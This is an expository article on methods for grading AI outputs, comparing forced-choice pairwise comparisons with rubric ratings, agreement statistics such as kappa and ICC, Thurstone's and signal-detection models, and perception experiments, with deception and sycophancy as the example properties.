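# Detecting properties of AI outputs by forced choice when rubric graders disagree

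## What rubric ratings, agreement scores and forced choice measure

Someone usually has to read a language model's outputs to tell whether they are accurate, evasive, rude or flattering. A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't measure how misleading the answer is. Evaluators usually write a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale or a yes/no label for each, and have graders apply it to one output at a time. Careful evaluators give the same outputs to more than one grader, and the scores often differ. Large disagreements can hide the difference between two AI systems, and the evaluators may conclude that the systems do not differ or that nobody can measure the property.

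Psychologists and survey researchers have long used forced choice, in which a judge sees two things side by side and picks the one with more of some quality. Whether this helps with AI outputs depends on whether graders agree more often when they compare, whether they are right more often, and whether they detect the property they were asked about or only something that often accompanies it, such as length. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because graders can agree on a wrong answer.

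### Ratings, choices and the question asked

A rubric rating is a score or label that a grader gives to one output at a time against written criteria. Each line of the rubric is a rubric item. Forced choice here means that the grader sees two outputs and must pick one. Many comparison studies allow ties, so a grader who sees no difference can record that instead of picking.

A property question asks about a named property, such as "which answer is more sycophantic?", while a preference question asks only "which answer is better?" Graders answering a preference question have to decide what counts and how much, so their choices mix many properties in unknown proportions. What follows is mostly about two properties, deception and sycophancy. Deception means leaving the reader with a false impression, and sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good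 advice.

The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a large language model used in place of human graders. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use "forced choice" for any task in which the grader must pick exactly one of the listed options, such as "yes" or "no" to whether a single output is toxic. They contrast this with letting the grader select every option that seems reasonable. A result about forced choice in their sense may therefore not involve comparing two outputs, and their pairwise comparisons can include "tie" as an option. They worry that a grader who finds both labels defensible has to pick one, so the doubt goes unrecorded. The same problem arises when a grader finds two outputs equally flattering and no tie is available.

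Evaluators usually convert forced choices into one strength score per output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking output A over output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the strengths of the two outputs, and evaluators find the strengths that best fit the choices. Nobody has to judge every pair. In *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) ranked 91 student characteristics by importance, which makes 4,095 possible pairs. They gave each respondent fifty random pairs and pooled the answers with the Elo algorithm, which chess federations use to rate players.

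Forced choice produces relative scores. On the scale used by Routh and colleagues, zero means the least important item in the set and one means the most important, but no point on the scale means "unimportant". Likewise, forced choice can rank a hundred AI answers by sycophancy without showing whether any of them is sycophantic enough to matter. An evaluator who needs to know how many answers exceed a threshold still needs ratings, or at least a reference output whose position relative to that threshold is known.

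### Agreement scores

Evaluators summarise how well graders match with one of several scores, which differ in what they correct for. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys them for language research. Percent agreement is the share of outputs that received the same label from both graders, and it corrects for nothing. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

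kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that graders agree as often as chance would produce, 1 means perfect agreement, and negative values mean that they agree less often than chance would produce. Weighted kappa adds partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle any number of graders, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between graders and noise.

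Agreement scores can differ widely on the same data. Suppose rater A scores six outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and rater B scores them 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. They never give the same score. By chance they could match only on a 2 or a 3, with probability 1/9 for each, so chance agreement is 2/9 and kappa is (0 − 2/9) / (1 − 2/9), or about −0.29. But their rank correlation is 1, because B's scores are always one point higher than A's and both raters put the outputs in the same order.

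| Agreement score | Treatment of the one-point gap | Value for the six outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | a plain miss | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | a plain miss, corrected for chance | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval scale | a small miss, corrected for chance | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | a small miss, corrected for chance | 0.57 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | counts against the raters | 0.62 |
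| ICC, consistency | ignored | 1.00 |

If the two raters' choices followed their scores, they would pick the same output in all twelve pairs where either rater gives the outputs different scores. An evaluator who reported only kappa would miss this agreement and judge the raters very unreliable.

Rare labels make agreement scores hard to interpret. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 outputs as deceptive, but only one output is flagged by both. They agree on that output and on the 91 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 92%. But two people who flag 5% of outputs at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. If each had flagged half of the outputs, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether the low figure is fair. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood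 for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa is calculated as if graders always guess, so graders who correctly see that nearly every case belongs to one class get no credit for it. Gwet's AC1, which was designed for lopsided labels, is 0.91 for these hundred outputs. For someone who cares about the deceptive outputs, I think the raw count is more informative than either score, because it shows that both raters flagged only one of the nine outputs that at least one of them flagged.

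Kappa is undefined when two annotators give every item the same label. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators labelled features of 77 refusals by AI models, and neither marked any refusal as containing a hedge. Their observed agreement and chance agreement on that label were both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. Their perfect agreement is no evidence that they could recognise a hedge.

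The third example concerns the number of graders. If one grader's scores have a reliability of r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders as

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and ten graders, the formula gives 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, so average ratings can be fairly reliable even when single graders look nearly useless. The formula holds up well in practice. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked it on a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the mean of all 13 had 0.95. In a new replication, predictions from only two ratings per pair closely matched the measured values. Averaging also improves reliability in evaluations of AI answers, though single ratings start lower. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar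 fusion questions?*, single-rater ICCs for chatbot answers about back surgery ranged from 0.15 for relevance to 0.52 for quality, while ICCs for the average of three raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.77.

Low single-rater reliability does not by itself show that a set of scores contains no information. A comparison of ratings with forced choice should therefore use the same number of graders for both methods or, preferably, the same amount of grading time. Averaging removes only errors that differ from grader to grader, however. If all the graders mistake a confident tone for accuracy, their average will be a very reliable measure of tone. James notes that agreement shows that a scheme is applied consistently, but not whether it captures what it is supposed to. This is true of forced choices as well as scores.

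### Why graders disagree, and what forced choice could change

The case for forced choice is strongest when graders perceive the same thing but give it different scores. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* (Sung and Wu, 2018) describes such response styles. Some people keep to the middle of a scale, some go to the ends, and some agree with whatever they are asked. Forced choice rules out these habits because graders cannot mark both outputs high. It also avoids the ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale. Routh and colleagues switched to paired comparisons because earlier students, scoring 62 characteristics on a seven-point scale, had rated every theme "important" or "very important", so the scores hardly separated the characteristics.

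The share of disagreement that comes from graders' general leniency or strictness varies a good deal, and in at least one large dataset it was very small. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer met a given rubric item. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. (They marked 77% of items as met, so chance agreement would be about 65%, and the split rate corresponds to a kappa of somewhat under 0.4.) General leniency or strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 of a percentage point. A method that only cancelled out leniency would therefore have gained almost nothing here, though yes/no labels leave less room for personal style than a seven-point scale. About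 82% of the variation was specific to the particular case rather than to the physician or the rubric item. Since no physician graded the same case twice, nobody can tell how much of that was inconsistency from one day to the next.

The physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones, though part of that pattern follows from the arithmetic of yes/no votes. Where each grader draws the line matters most in borderline cases. Signal detection theory calls this line the criterion and distinguishes it from d-prime, which measures how distinct two kinds of output seem to the grader. A grader comparing two outputs doesn't need to draw a line but does need to be able to tell them apart, which may not be possible when both are borderline.

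Forced choice could help with some of the problems that vague rubric items cause, but not all of them. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the rubric that the US intelligence services use to check the reasoning in analysts' reports. The rubric is detailed, with a description of each level and notes on what to watch for. Fifteen raters with experience of marking essays trained on it together for two hours and then scored 64 reports. The ICC was 0.366 for a single rater and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. One rater said afterwards, "I often had trouble distinguishing between fair and good". Forced choice could help with that complaint, since the grader only has to say which report is better on an item, not find the boundary between two levels. It would not help with another problem the raters found, that some items covered several attributes at once, because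 a grader comparing two reports on such an item must still decide which attribute to go by. Sometimes it is easier to fix the rubric. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped a single item, on the use of visual information, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters would have achieved.

Missing facts seem a harder obstacle. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The figure was 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical and more detail would not have resolved it. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Showing the grader a second answer does not supply the patient's history. It might help a little if the two answers contradict each other, because the grader then knows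 which claim to check. But a grader who cannot check it still has to guess which answer is false, and this matters most when the property being judged is deception.

Graders can also understand the outputs and still disagree about what they are looking for. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of human judgments on pairs of AI answers. In one, four annotators per pair said which answer they preferred, with ties allowed, and weighted kappa was 0.268. In the other, annotators reviewed both answers and scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the preferences implied by the scores had a weighted kappa of 0.389. The pairs and the annotators differed, so these figures do not rank the two methods, but they do show that comparing answers does not by itself produce agreement. The researchers read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and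 attributed most of the disagreements to taste or unclear requests. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

Asking about a single property, such as sycophancy, would remove some of this disagreement, because graders would not need to weigh up headings and bullet points. But they could still disagree about what sycophancy is. Suppose one grader counts warm praise as sycophantic and another counts only giving way on a point of fact. If one answer is full of praise but corrects the user's false claim, and the other is cool in tone but accepts it, the two graders will consistently pick opposite answers. Forced choice cannot fix this, and may make it harder to notice, because a single choice reveals less about a grader's reasons than scores on several rubric items do.

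When a property is rare, the selection of outputs matters more than the grading format. If 5 of 100 outputs are deceptive, only 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs, fewer than one in ten, contain one deceptive output and one honest one. If pairs were chosen at random for forced choice, graders would spend most of their effort on pairs without this contrast. An evaluator who already knows or suspects which outputs are deceptive can match each with an honest one and put the deceptive one first in half of the pairs. The correct answers are then evenly split between the two positions, so unbalanced labels no longer distort kappa. But much of this gain comes from choosing the outputs, so ratings of a balanced set would benefit too.

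Finally, the outputs may not differ. Marcoci and colleagues point out that ICC falls when the things being rated are very similar, even if the raters are good. If the true variance between outputs equals the variance from rating noise, the ICC is 0.5. If the true variance drops to a tenth of that and the noise stays the same, the ICC falls to 0.09. An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the graders are poor or the outputs are similar. Forced choice does not solve this problem, and it can mislead because graders must pick one output from every pair, even when the two do not differ. If the graders pick at random, they will agree about half of the time, and the evaluator will probably recognise the pattern. But if two answers are equally honest and the graders all lean towards the longer one, they will agree almost perfectly about a difference in honesty that does not exist.

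## Why comparing two outputs can show a difference that ratings miss

Graders can agree about a difference that does not exist, so their agreement alone does not show that forced choice detects real differences. The argument that it does relies on a model of how a reader forms an impression of an output and turns it into a judgment. Psychologists have used versions of this model for about a century, and it predicts how often a grader will be right with forced choice and with ratings.

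### Impressions, criteria and d-prime

The model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens several times will not always pick the same one, so the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. Thurstone treated the impressions of one specimen as a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's position on the scale, and the width shows how much the impressions vary. Ambiguous specimens have wide curves.

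A judge who has to pick the better of A and B picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The further apart the two centres are, relative to the widths, the more often A wins. Thurstone could therefore work backwards from the share of choices that A wins to the distance between A and B:

S_A − S_B = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 r σ_A σ_B)

Here S is a specimen's position, σ is the width of its curve, and r is the correlation between the two impressions when a judge forms them together. The share of choices that A wins determines z, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at 84%. Fitting all these values for a long list of specimens was impractical, so Thurstone offered simplified versions. The simplest, his Case V, gives all the curves the same width and sets r to zero. The distance between A and B is then 1.41 × z widths. If A wins 76% of the time, z is about 0.71 and A lies one width above B.

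Signal detection theory models single judgments in the same way. Suppose a grader reads honest and deceptive outputs, and each leaves an impression of how deceptive it is. The impressions of honest outputs are distributed around 0 and those of deceptive outputs around d-prime (d′), both with a standard deviation of 1. If d′ is 0.5, the two distributions overlap heavily, and many honest outputs seem more deceptive than the average deceptive one. The grader labels an output "deceptive" if the impression it leaves is above a threshold called the criterion.

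Researchers can use how often a person says yes to each kind of item to estimate d′ and the criterion separately. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a toy example in which people accept 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones. The z-values for 80% and 40% are 0.842 and −0.253, and the difference between them, 1.095, is d′. These people also lean towards yes, since they accept 30 of the 50 sentences when only 25 are acceptable. A stricter group with the same d′ would accept fewer sentences of both kinds. The two groups would disagree about many sentences even though they were equally good at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

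The accuracy of each method follows from the two curves. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below x widths above its centre. An unbiased grader puts the criterion halfway between the curves, at d′/2. An honest output then falls on the correct side with probability Φ(d′/2), and so does a deceptive one:

accuracy of a single judgment = Φ(d′/2)

In forced choice, the grader subtracts one impression from the other. The difference centres on d′. Its width is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The grader is right whenever the difference is above zero:

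accuracy of a forced choice = Φ(d′/√2)

With d′ = 0.5, these come to about 60% and 64%.

### What the extra accuracy costs

The grader reads two outputs to reach 64% accuracy and only one to reach 60%, so the rise does not show that comparing itself helps. To show that graders can detect the property at all, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 200 single judgments at 60% accuracy or about 100 pairs at 64%. The grader reads about 200 outputs either way.

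When d′ is small, forced choice and judging one output at a time require about the same total reading. The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of accuracy's distance from 50%. That distance is √2 times larger for forced choice, so it needs half as many judgments, but each requires twice as much reading. If forced choice raises accuracy by a few points, the gain may therefore come only from showing the judge a second output.

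Asking graders for fewer judgments still saves time if deciding takes longer than reading. For long AI outputs, reading probably takes longer, though a grader comparing two answers to the same prompt only has to read the prompt once.

### What a comparison removes

The 60% figure assumes that every grader uses the best possible criterion. A cautious grader whose criterion lies 1.5 widths above the midpoint would flag about 11% of deceptive outputs and 4% of honest ones, and overall accuracy would fall to 53%. Showing that the two flag rates differ would then take about 490 outputs instead of 200. This grader perceives as much as before, but most of the impressions fall below the criterion and so get the same label.

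Ratings also become less accurate when graders use different criteria. If each output goes to a different grader, and the graders' criteria vary around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy drops to 57% and the evaluator needs about 400 outputs. Under forced choice, the same graders would still be right 64% of the time, because deciding which of two impressions is stronger doesn't depend on a grader's personal criterion.

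An evaluator can remove some of this damage without forced choice by giving every grader equal numbers of both kinds of output and comparing the flag rates within each grader. Some groups of graders, such as the HealthBench physicians, have little of it to remove. It is harder to correct for a criterion that shifts during the session. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* explains why it might shift. To do well at yes/no judgments, an observer has to adjust the criterion to the range of sounds in the session and remember it, but doesn't need to do either to judge whether a sound came from the left or the right. The effect was subtle in that paper's data, however.

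A comparison also removes influences that the two outputs share. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the two impressions rise together and r is positive. With AI outputs, the prompt is a more obvious source of shared variation. A question about a company's safety record may make every answer look evasive, and a request for feedback on a poem may make every answer look flattering. These effects add noise when graders rate outputs from different prompts, but they cancel when graders compare two answers to the same prompt.

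With equal widths, the accuracy of forced choice becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))). In the table, d′ stays at 0.5, measured against all the noise in a single rating, and the statistical test is the same as before. In every row, single judgments would be 60% accurate and need about 200 outputs.

| Correlation between the two impressions | Accuracy of forced choice | Pairs needed | Outputs read |
|---|---|---|---|
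| 0 | 64% | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 51 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 22 | 44 |

Comparing two outputs helps most when they have a lot in common, and would help little if they came from unrelated prompts. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually good specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He expected this effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey.

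### Rating both outputs and subtracting

A grader could also rate both answers to a prompt, and the evaluator could subtract one score from the other, which would cancel the effects of the prompt and the grader's leniency. Under the model, this can outperform forced choice because the subtraction keeps the size of the difference, while a choice records only its direction. How well it works depends on the rating scale. The figures below again use d′ = 0.5 and the same test, with one grader judging both outputs in each pair and no shared noise.

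| What the grader records | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| A fine-grained score for each output that tracks the impression exactly | 63 |
| A forced choice | 100 |
| A yes/no label for each output, criterion at the midpoint | 102 |
| A yes/no label for each output, criterion 1.5 widths too high | about 250 |

Yes/no labels with a badly placed criterion do worst because they produce so many ties. The grader gives both outputs the same label in about 86% of pairs, and those pairs contribute nothing to the comparison. A seven-point scale also produces many ties when nearly every output gets a six or a seven.

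The 63 in the top row is correct only if graders can turn an impression into a number without error. If that step adds noise, the figure rises in proportion to the added variance, reaching 100 when that variance is about 0.6 times the variance of the impression. Beyond that point, forced choice needs fewer pairs than subtraction.

This step is likely to add considerable noise. Lockhead argues that people judge the intensity of a stimulus in relation to its context and their memories, rather than reporting it directly. If so, an output's rating depends partly on which outputs the grader read before it, and two ratings made ten minutes apart have different contexts. Sung and Wu cite psychologists who hold that people are much better at comparative judgments than at absolute ones. That generalisation needs testing for each kind of task, since the table shows that good ratings would be the better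 method.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker to give numerical answers or to pick the larger of two. They turned the numerical answers into choices by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. The taglines and the search results had none, so "error" in those two rows is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

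| Task | Error, direct choices | Error, ratings turned into choices | Median time, choices | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
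| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct choices had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, so subtracting ratings does not generally reproduce the choices people make when they compare. But in the two tasks that involved reading text, spelling and taglines, the gap was only two points, favoring choosing in one and rating in the other. With about 50 workers in each group, differences that small could easily be chance. Choosing was faster than rating in every task, but it saved the least time on taglines, where it took about three quarters as long.

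The error rates also allow a rough check against the threshold of 0.6. If all the pairs within a task were equally hard, the converted ratings would have had about 2.7 times the noise variance of direct choices for circles and 2.3 times for piano notes, well above the break-even ratio of 1.6. For ages, distances and spelling, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6, which would make subtracting ratings as good as forced choice or slightly better. Judging an AI output for sycophancy is more like rating a tagline than judging the size of a circle, so these results only weakly support expecting a large gain from forced choice.

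### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model uses graders' choices to estimate a strength for each output. It is nearly the same as Thurstone's Case V, but uses a slightly different curve in place of the bell curve. Suppose graders pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each gap in strength is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so A is about 2 above C, and the model predicts that graders will pick A over C 88% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 89%.

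The choice of pairs affects the precision of the scores. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that if graders compare each output only with the next one in a chain, the scores' total squared error in the worst case grows at least with the cube of the number of outputs. It grows only with the square if graders compare every output with every other, or all outputs with a single reference. In their experiments with workers, the chain also did worst, and the all-pairs design did best. A single reference output suits AI evaluation well because it can also serve as the fixed point that a relative scale lacks. The reference should not be extreme, because if it loses every comparison, graders' choices give almost no information about how the other outputs differ. The comparisons must also link all the outputs, directly or indirectly. If graders compare model X's answers only with each other,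 and model Y's only with each other, nobody can put the two sets on one scale.

Whether scores built from choices are more accurate than averaged ratings is the question of an earlier paper from the same group, by Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They assumed bell-shaped noise in both methods and compared the best achievable error for the same number of judgments. If graders make n judgments about d outputs, and a single rating has noise variance σ_r², the expected squared error per output is

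σ_r² × d / n

For comparisons with noise variance σ_c², the error is also proportional to d/n, multiplied by σ_c² and a factor that depends on how spread out the outputs are relative to the noise. More data therefore reduces the error at the same rate for both methods, so the size of the evaluation doesn't determine which is more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in ratings.

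The proofs do not establish how much less noisy comparisons must be than ratings for forced choice to win. Even in the most favourable case, the 2014 bounds guarantee a win for forced choice only if the ratings have at least 80 times the noise variance of the comparisons. The true threshold lies somewhere in a very wide range, and the 2015 paper leaves finding it to future work. The analysis also counts judgments rather than outputs read, which favours forced choice because each comparison requires reading two outputs. The 2014 paper's practical advice is sounder than its constants. It recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing between them. For AI outputs, that means testing both methods on a small set of planted differences.

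The group also built scores from real data, taking five workers at random from each version of a task and repeating this 100 times. Squared error was much lower with choices than with ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330), somewhat lower for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about equal for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Choices gave a better ranking in all three tasks. For spelling, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.277 with choices and 0.129 with ratings.

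The result for distances deserves some doubt. The group reported in 2014 that 46% of the converted distance ratings were wrong and revised this to 20% in 2015, but the scores built from five workers were the same in both papers. Those scores have a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances, which fits an error rate of 46% much better than 20%.

### Naming the property

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. Food scientists learned this from the triangle test, in which a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Some tasters do no better than chance at this but often answer correctly when asked which of the three is strongest. The statistician N. T. Gridgeman called this the "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators" in 1970, and J. E. R. Frijters showed in 1979 that Thurstone's model resolves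 it.

Suppose two cups hold a weak drink and a third holds a strong one. On one trial, the weak cups seem to have strengths of −1.0 and 0.2, and the strong cup 0.9. A taster looking for the strongest cup correctly picks the one at 0.9. A taster looking for the odd one out finds the two cups that seem most alike, here 0.2 and 0.9, and wrongly picks the remaining cup, which is weak. Both tasters have the same impressions, but the odd-one-out rule easily leads to errors when noise makes two identical drinks seem different.

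A taster who guesses is right 33% of the time in both tests. With d′ = 1, the model predicts about 42% correct in the triangle test and about 63% when the taster has to pick the strongest drink. With the same statistical requirements as before, detecting a difference would take about 250 triangle tests but only about 20 tests in which the taster picks the strongest. An evaluator who ran 50 triangle tests would probably conclude that the tasters could not tell the drinks apart.

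Asking graders whether two AI answers "differ in any important way" has a similar problem, because any two answers differ in many ways by accident. Asking which answer they prefer also weakens the signal, because graders weigh other properties too, and any that are unrelated to sycophancy add noise. With d′ = 0.5, if these properties add as much variance as the noise already in the comparison, graders who like sycophancy would pick the more sycophantic answer 60% of the time instead of 64%, and graders who dislike it would pick that answer 40% of the time instead of 36%. If half of the graders like flattery and half dislike it, their choices may not reveal it at all, even when every grader notices it.

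### Where forced choice fails

If d′ is zero, the accuracy formula gives Φ(0), or 50%, and adding graders or pairs will not raise it. This happens when a grader has to say which of two medical answers is false and cannot check either. A fluent deceptive answer may also seem more honest than a true one. In that case d′ is negative, and a majority vote of many graders will be wrong more often than a single grader.

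The model describes graders' impressions, which may have causes other than the property in the question. If longer answers seem more honest by one width, graders will pick the longer of two equally honest answers 76% of the time. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the shares of choices in his method "are merely proportions of similar judgments" and not of correct ones. An evaluator who wants to detect deception needs an outside standard, which Thurstone did not need because he wanted to measure perceived excellence.

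A forced-choice scale has no fixed zero, so if an update makes all of a model's answers more sycophantic by the same amount, comparisons among the new answers will look just like comparisons among the old ones. Only comparisons between old and new answers would reveal the change. The scale also has no fixed unit, because it measures distance relative to the graders' noise. Careful graders produce larger gaps in strength than careless ones for the same outputs, so a gap of 1 in one evaluation may not equal a gap of 1 in another.

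Forced choice also produces a winner in every pair, so a score in the middle of the ranking can mean either that nobody cares about an item or that some people like it and others dislike it. Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) discuss this problem in *CurmElo*, in which 400 people chose between invented five-letter words, with 1,000 words in the set and about 40 comparisons per word. To find the divisive words, they check whether a word's win rate falls steadily as its opponents get stronger, as it should if everybody is using roughly the same scale. Thurstone had a similar reservation, and thought it safe to pool a group's judgments only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Graders who disagree about whether praise counts as sycophancy are split in this way.

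Graders' criteria can still affect forced choice. The formula assumes that graders weigh both outputs equally, but Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, found that people in a memory test sometimes chose the left-hand item because they recognised it, without completing the comparison. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) re-analysed published perception data and found that the order of the stimuli had strong and widespread effects. If d′ is 0.5 and graders favour whichever output comes first by one width, they will be right 86% of the time when the deceptive output comes first and 36% of the time when it comes second. Over a balanced set this averages 61%, only slightly below the unbiased 64%. An evaluator who always put the deceptive output first would report 86% and greatly overestimate how well graders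 can tell the outputs apart.

Sankaran and colleagues summarise studies from psychological testing that compared forced choice directly with rating scales. These studies found forced choice less biased but also less reliable, so it may need larger samples. One comparison, on achievement motivation, found that rating scales were also more valid, while other studies found that forced choice predicted real-world outcomes better. Much of this research concerns questionnaires in which people choose between statements about themselves, so it applies only loosely to graders reading AI outputs. But the model also predicts that forced choice will be less reliable whenever ratings are good, because a choice discards the size of the difference, which graders could have expressed accurately on a scale.

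## Perception experiments that used both methods

According to the model, forced choice should help most when two outputs have a lot in common or when graders use different criteria, and help little when graders can rate well. Researchers have tested this by having people judge the same images, sounds or videos using both ratings and forced choice. Many of these experiments have no known right answer (there is no fact about which of two faces is more attractive, for example), so researchers can only check whether judges agree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. In a few experiments, the researchers created the difference themselves, for example by blurring an X-ray or synthesising a voice, so they could count how often the judges were right.

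### CT scans, gestures and faces

Clearer CT scans usually require more radiation, so hospitals need to know how much image quality they can give up. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) asked five radiologists and one trainee to judge two sets of 50 abdominal scans. Software had added noise to some scans, so quality varied a good deal in one set and less in the other. The observers scored every scan from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They also made forced choices between pairs of scans until a sorting program could put all 50 in order.

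Observers agreed with each other more when they used forced choice than when they used ratings. The ICC for the average of all six observers rose from 0.665 to 0.785 in the more varied set and from 0.276 to 0.562 in the less varied one, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both sets. The ratings were clustered, with more than 90% of scans getting a median score of 3 or 4.

However, each observer made about 220 comparisons per set but only 50 ratings, so each scan appeared in nearly nine comparisons. The Spearman-Brown formula suggests that about 11 observers rating the varied set would have matched the six who compared scans, with 550 ratings in total instead of 1,320 comparisons. For the less varied set, about 20 observers and 1,000 ratings would have been enough.

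The choice of agreement score also favoured the rankings. Hoeijmakers and colleagues used the version of the ICC that counts a general difference in strictness as disagreement, and observer 1 usually gave lower scores than observer 2. Rankings can't differ in strictness, because every observer's ranks run from 1 to 50 and average 25.5. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared if the researchers had converted each observer's ratings into ranks, without collecting any comparisons.

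Strictness matters less when the same person judges the same scans twice. The two sets shared 25 scans, which each observer judged twice, at least two weeks apart. The table gives the ICC between each observer's two judgments of these scans.

| Observer | Ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.267 | 0.826 |
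| 6 | 0.588 | 0.705 |

Observer 5 provides the strongest evidence for forced choice in this experiment. This person gave nearly every scan a 4 but ranked the scans in much the same order both times, so the ratings had hidden quite stable impressions. The two confidence intervals overlap for every observer except this one, because 25 scans are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely.

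Observer 4 became less consistent with forced choice. This may also be due to chance, though the sorting program could have contributed. If an observer prefers A to B and B to C, the program ranks A above C without showing the observer that pair, so one careless choice can put a scan in the wrong part of the ranking. Observer 4's two rankings were almost unrelated (ICC 0.078), but each was still a complete ranking from 1 to 50, and the researchers could not have told from either one alone that it was mostly noise.

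An experiment on animated characters came closer to using both methods equally. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) studied software that generates hand gestures to go with speech. The full version used both the sound and the text of the speech, and two reduced versions each used only one. The researchers recruited 130 people online and kept the 100 who passed attention checks. Each participant judged ten pairs of videos, in which the full version and a reduced version performed the same sentence. They judged the pairs once by choosing which character moved in the more human-like way, with ties allowed, and once by scoring each video from 1 to 5. Both times, the two videos in a pair appeared on the same page.

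The ICC for the average of 12 participants was 0.62 with ratings and 0.77 with comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.14 with ratings and 0.23 with comparisons. The kappas are much lower only because they describe one participant instead of the average of 12. Converting the ICCs to a single participant with the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.12 and 0.22, almost the same as the kappas.

In this experiment, the higher reliability of comparisons saved effort. Matching 12 people making comparisons would have required about 25 people giving ratings. A page took 31 seconds with ratings and 25 seconds with comparisons, so ratings would have taken about two and a half times as long in total. It would be fairer to judge comparisons against the difference between the two scores that a participant gave on the same page, because subtracting cancels that participant's general tendency to score high or low.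 The published figure of 0.62 appears to be for the raw scores.

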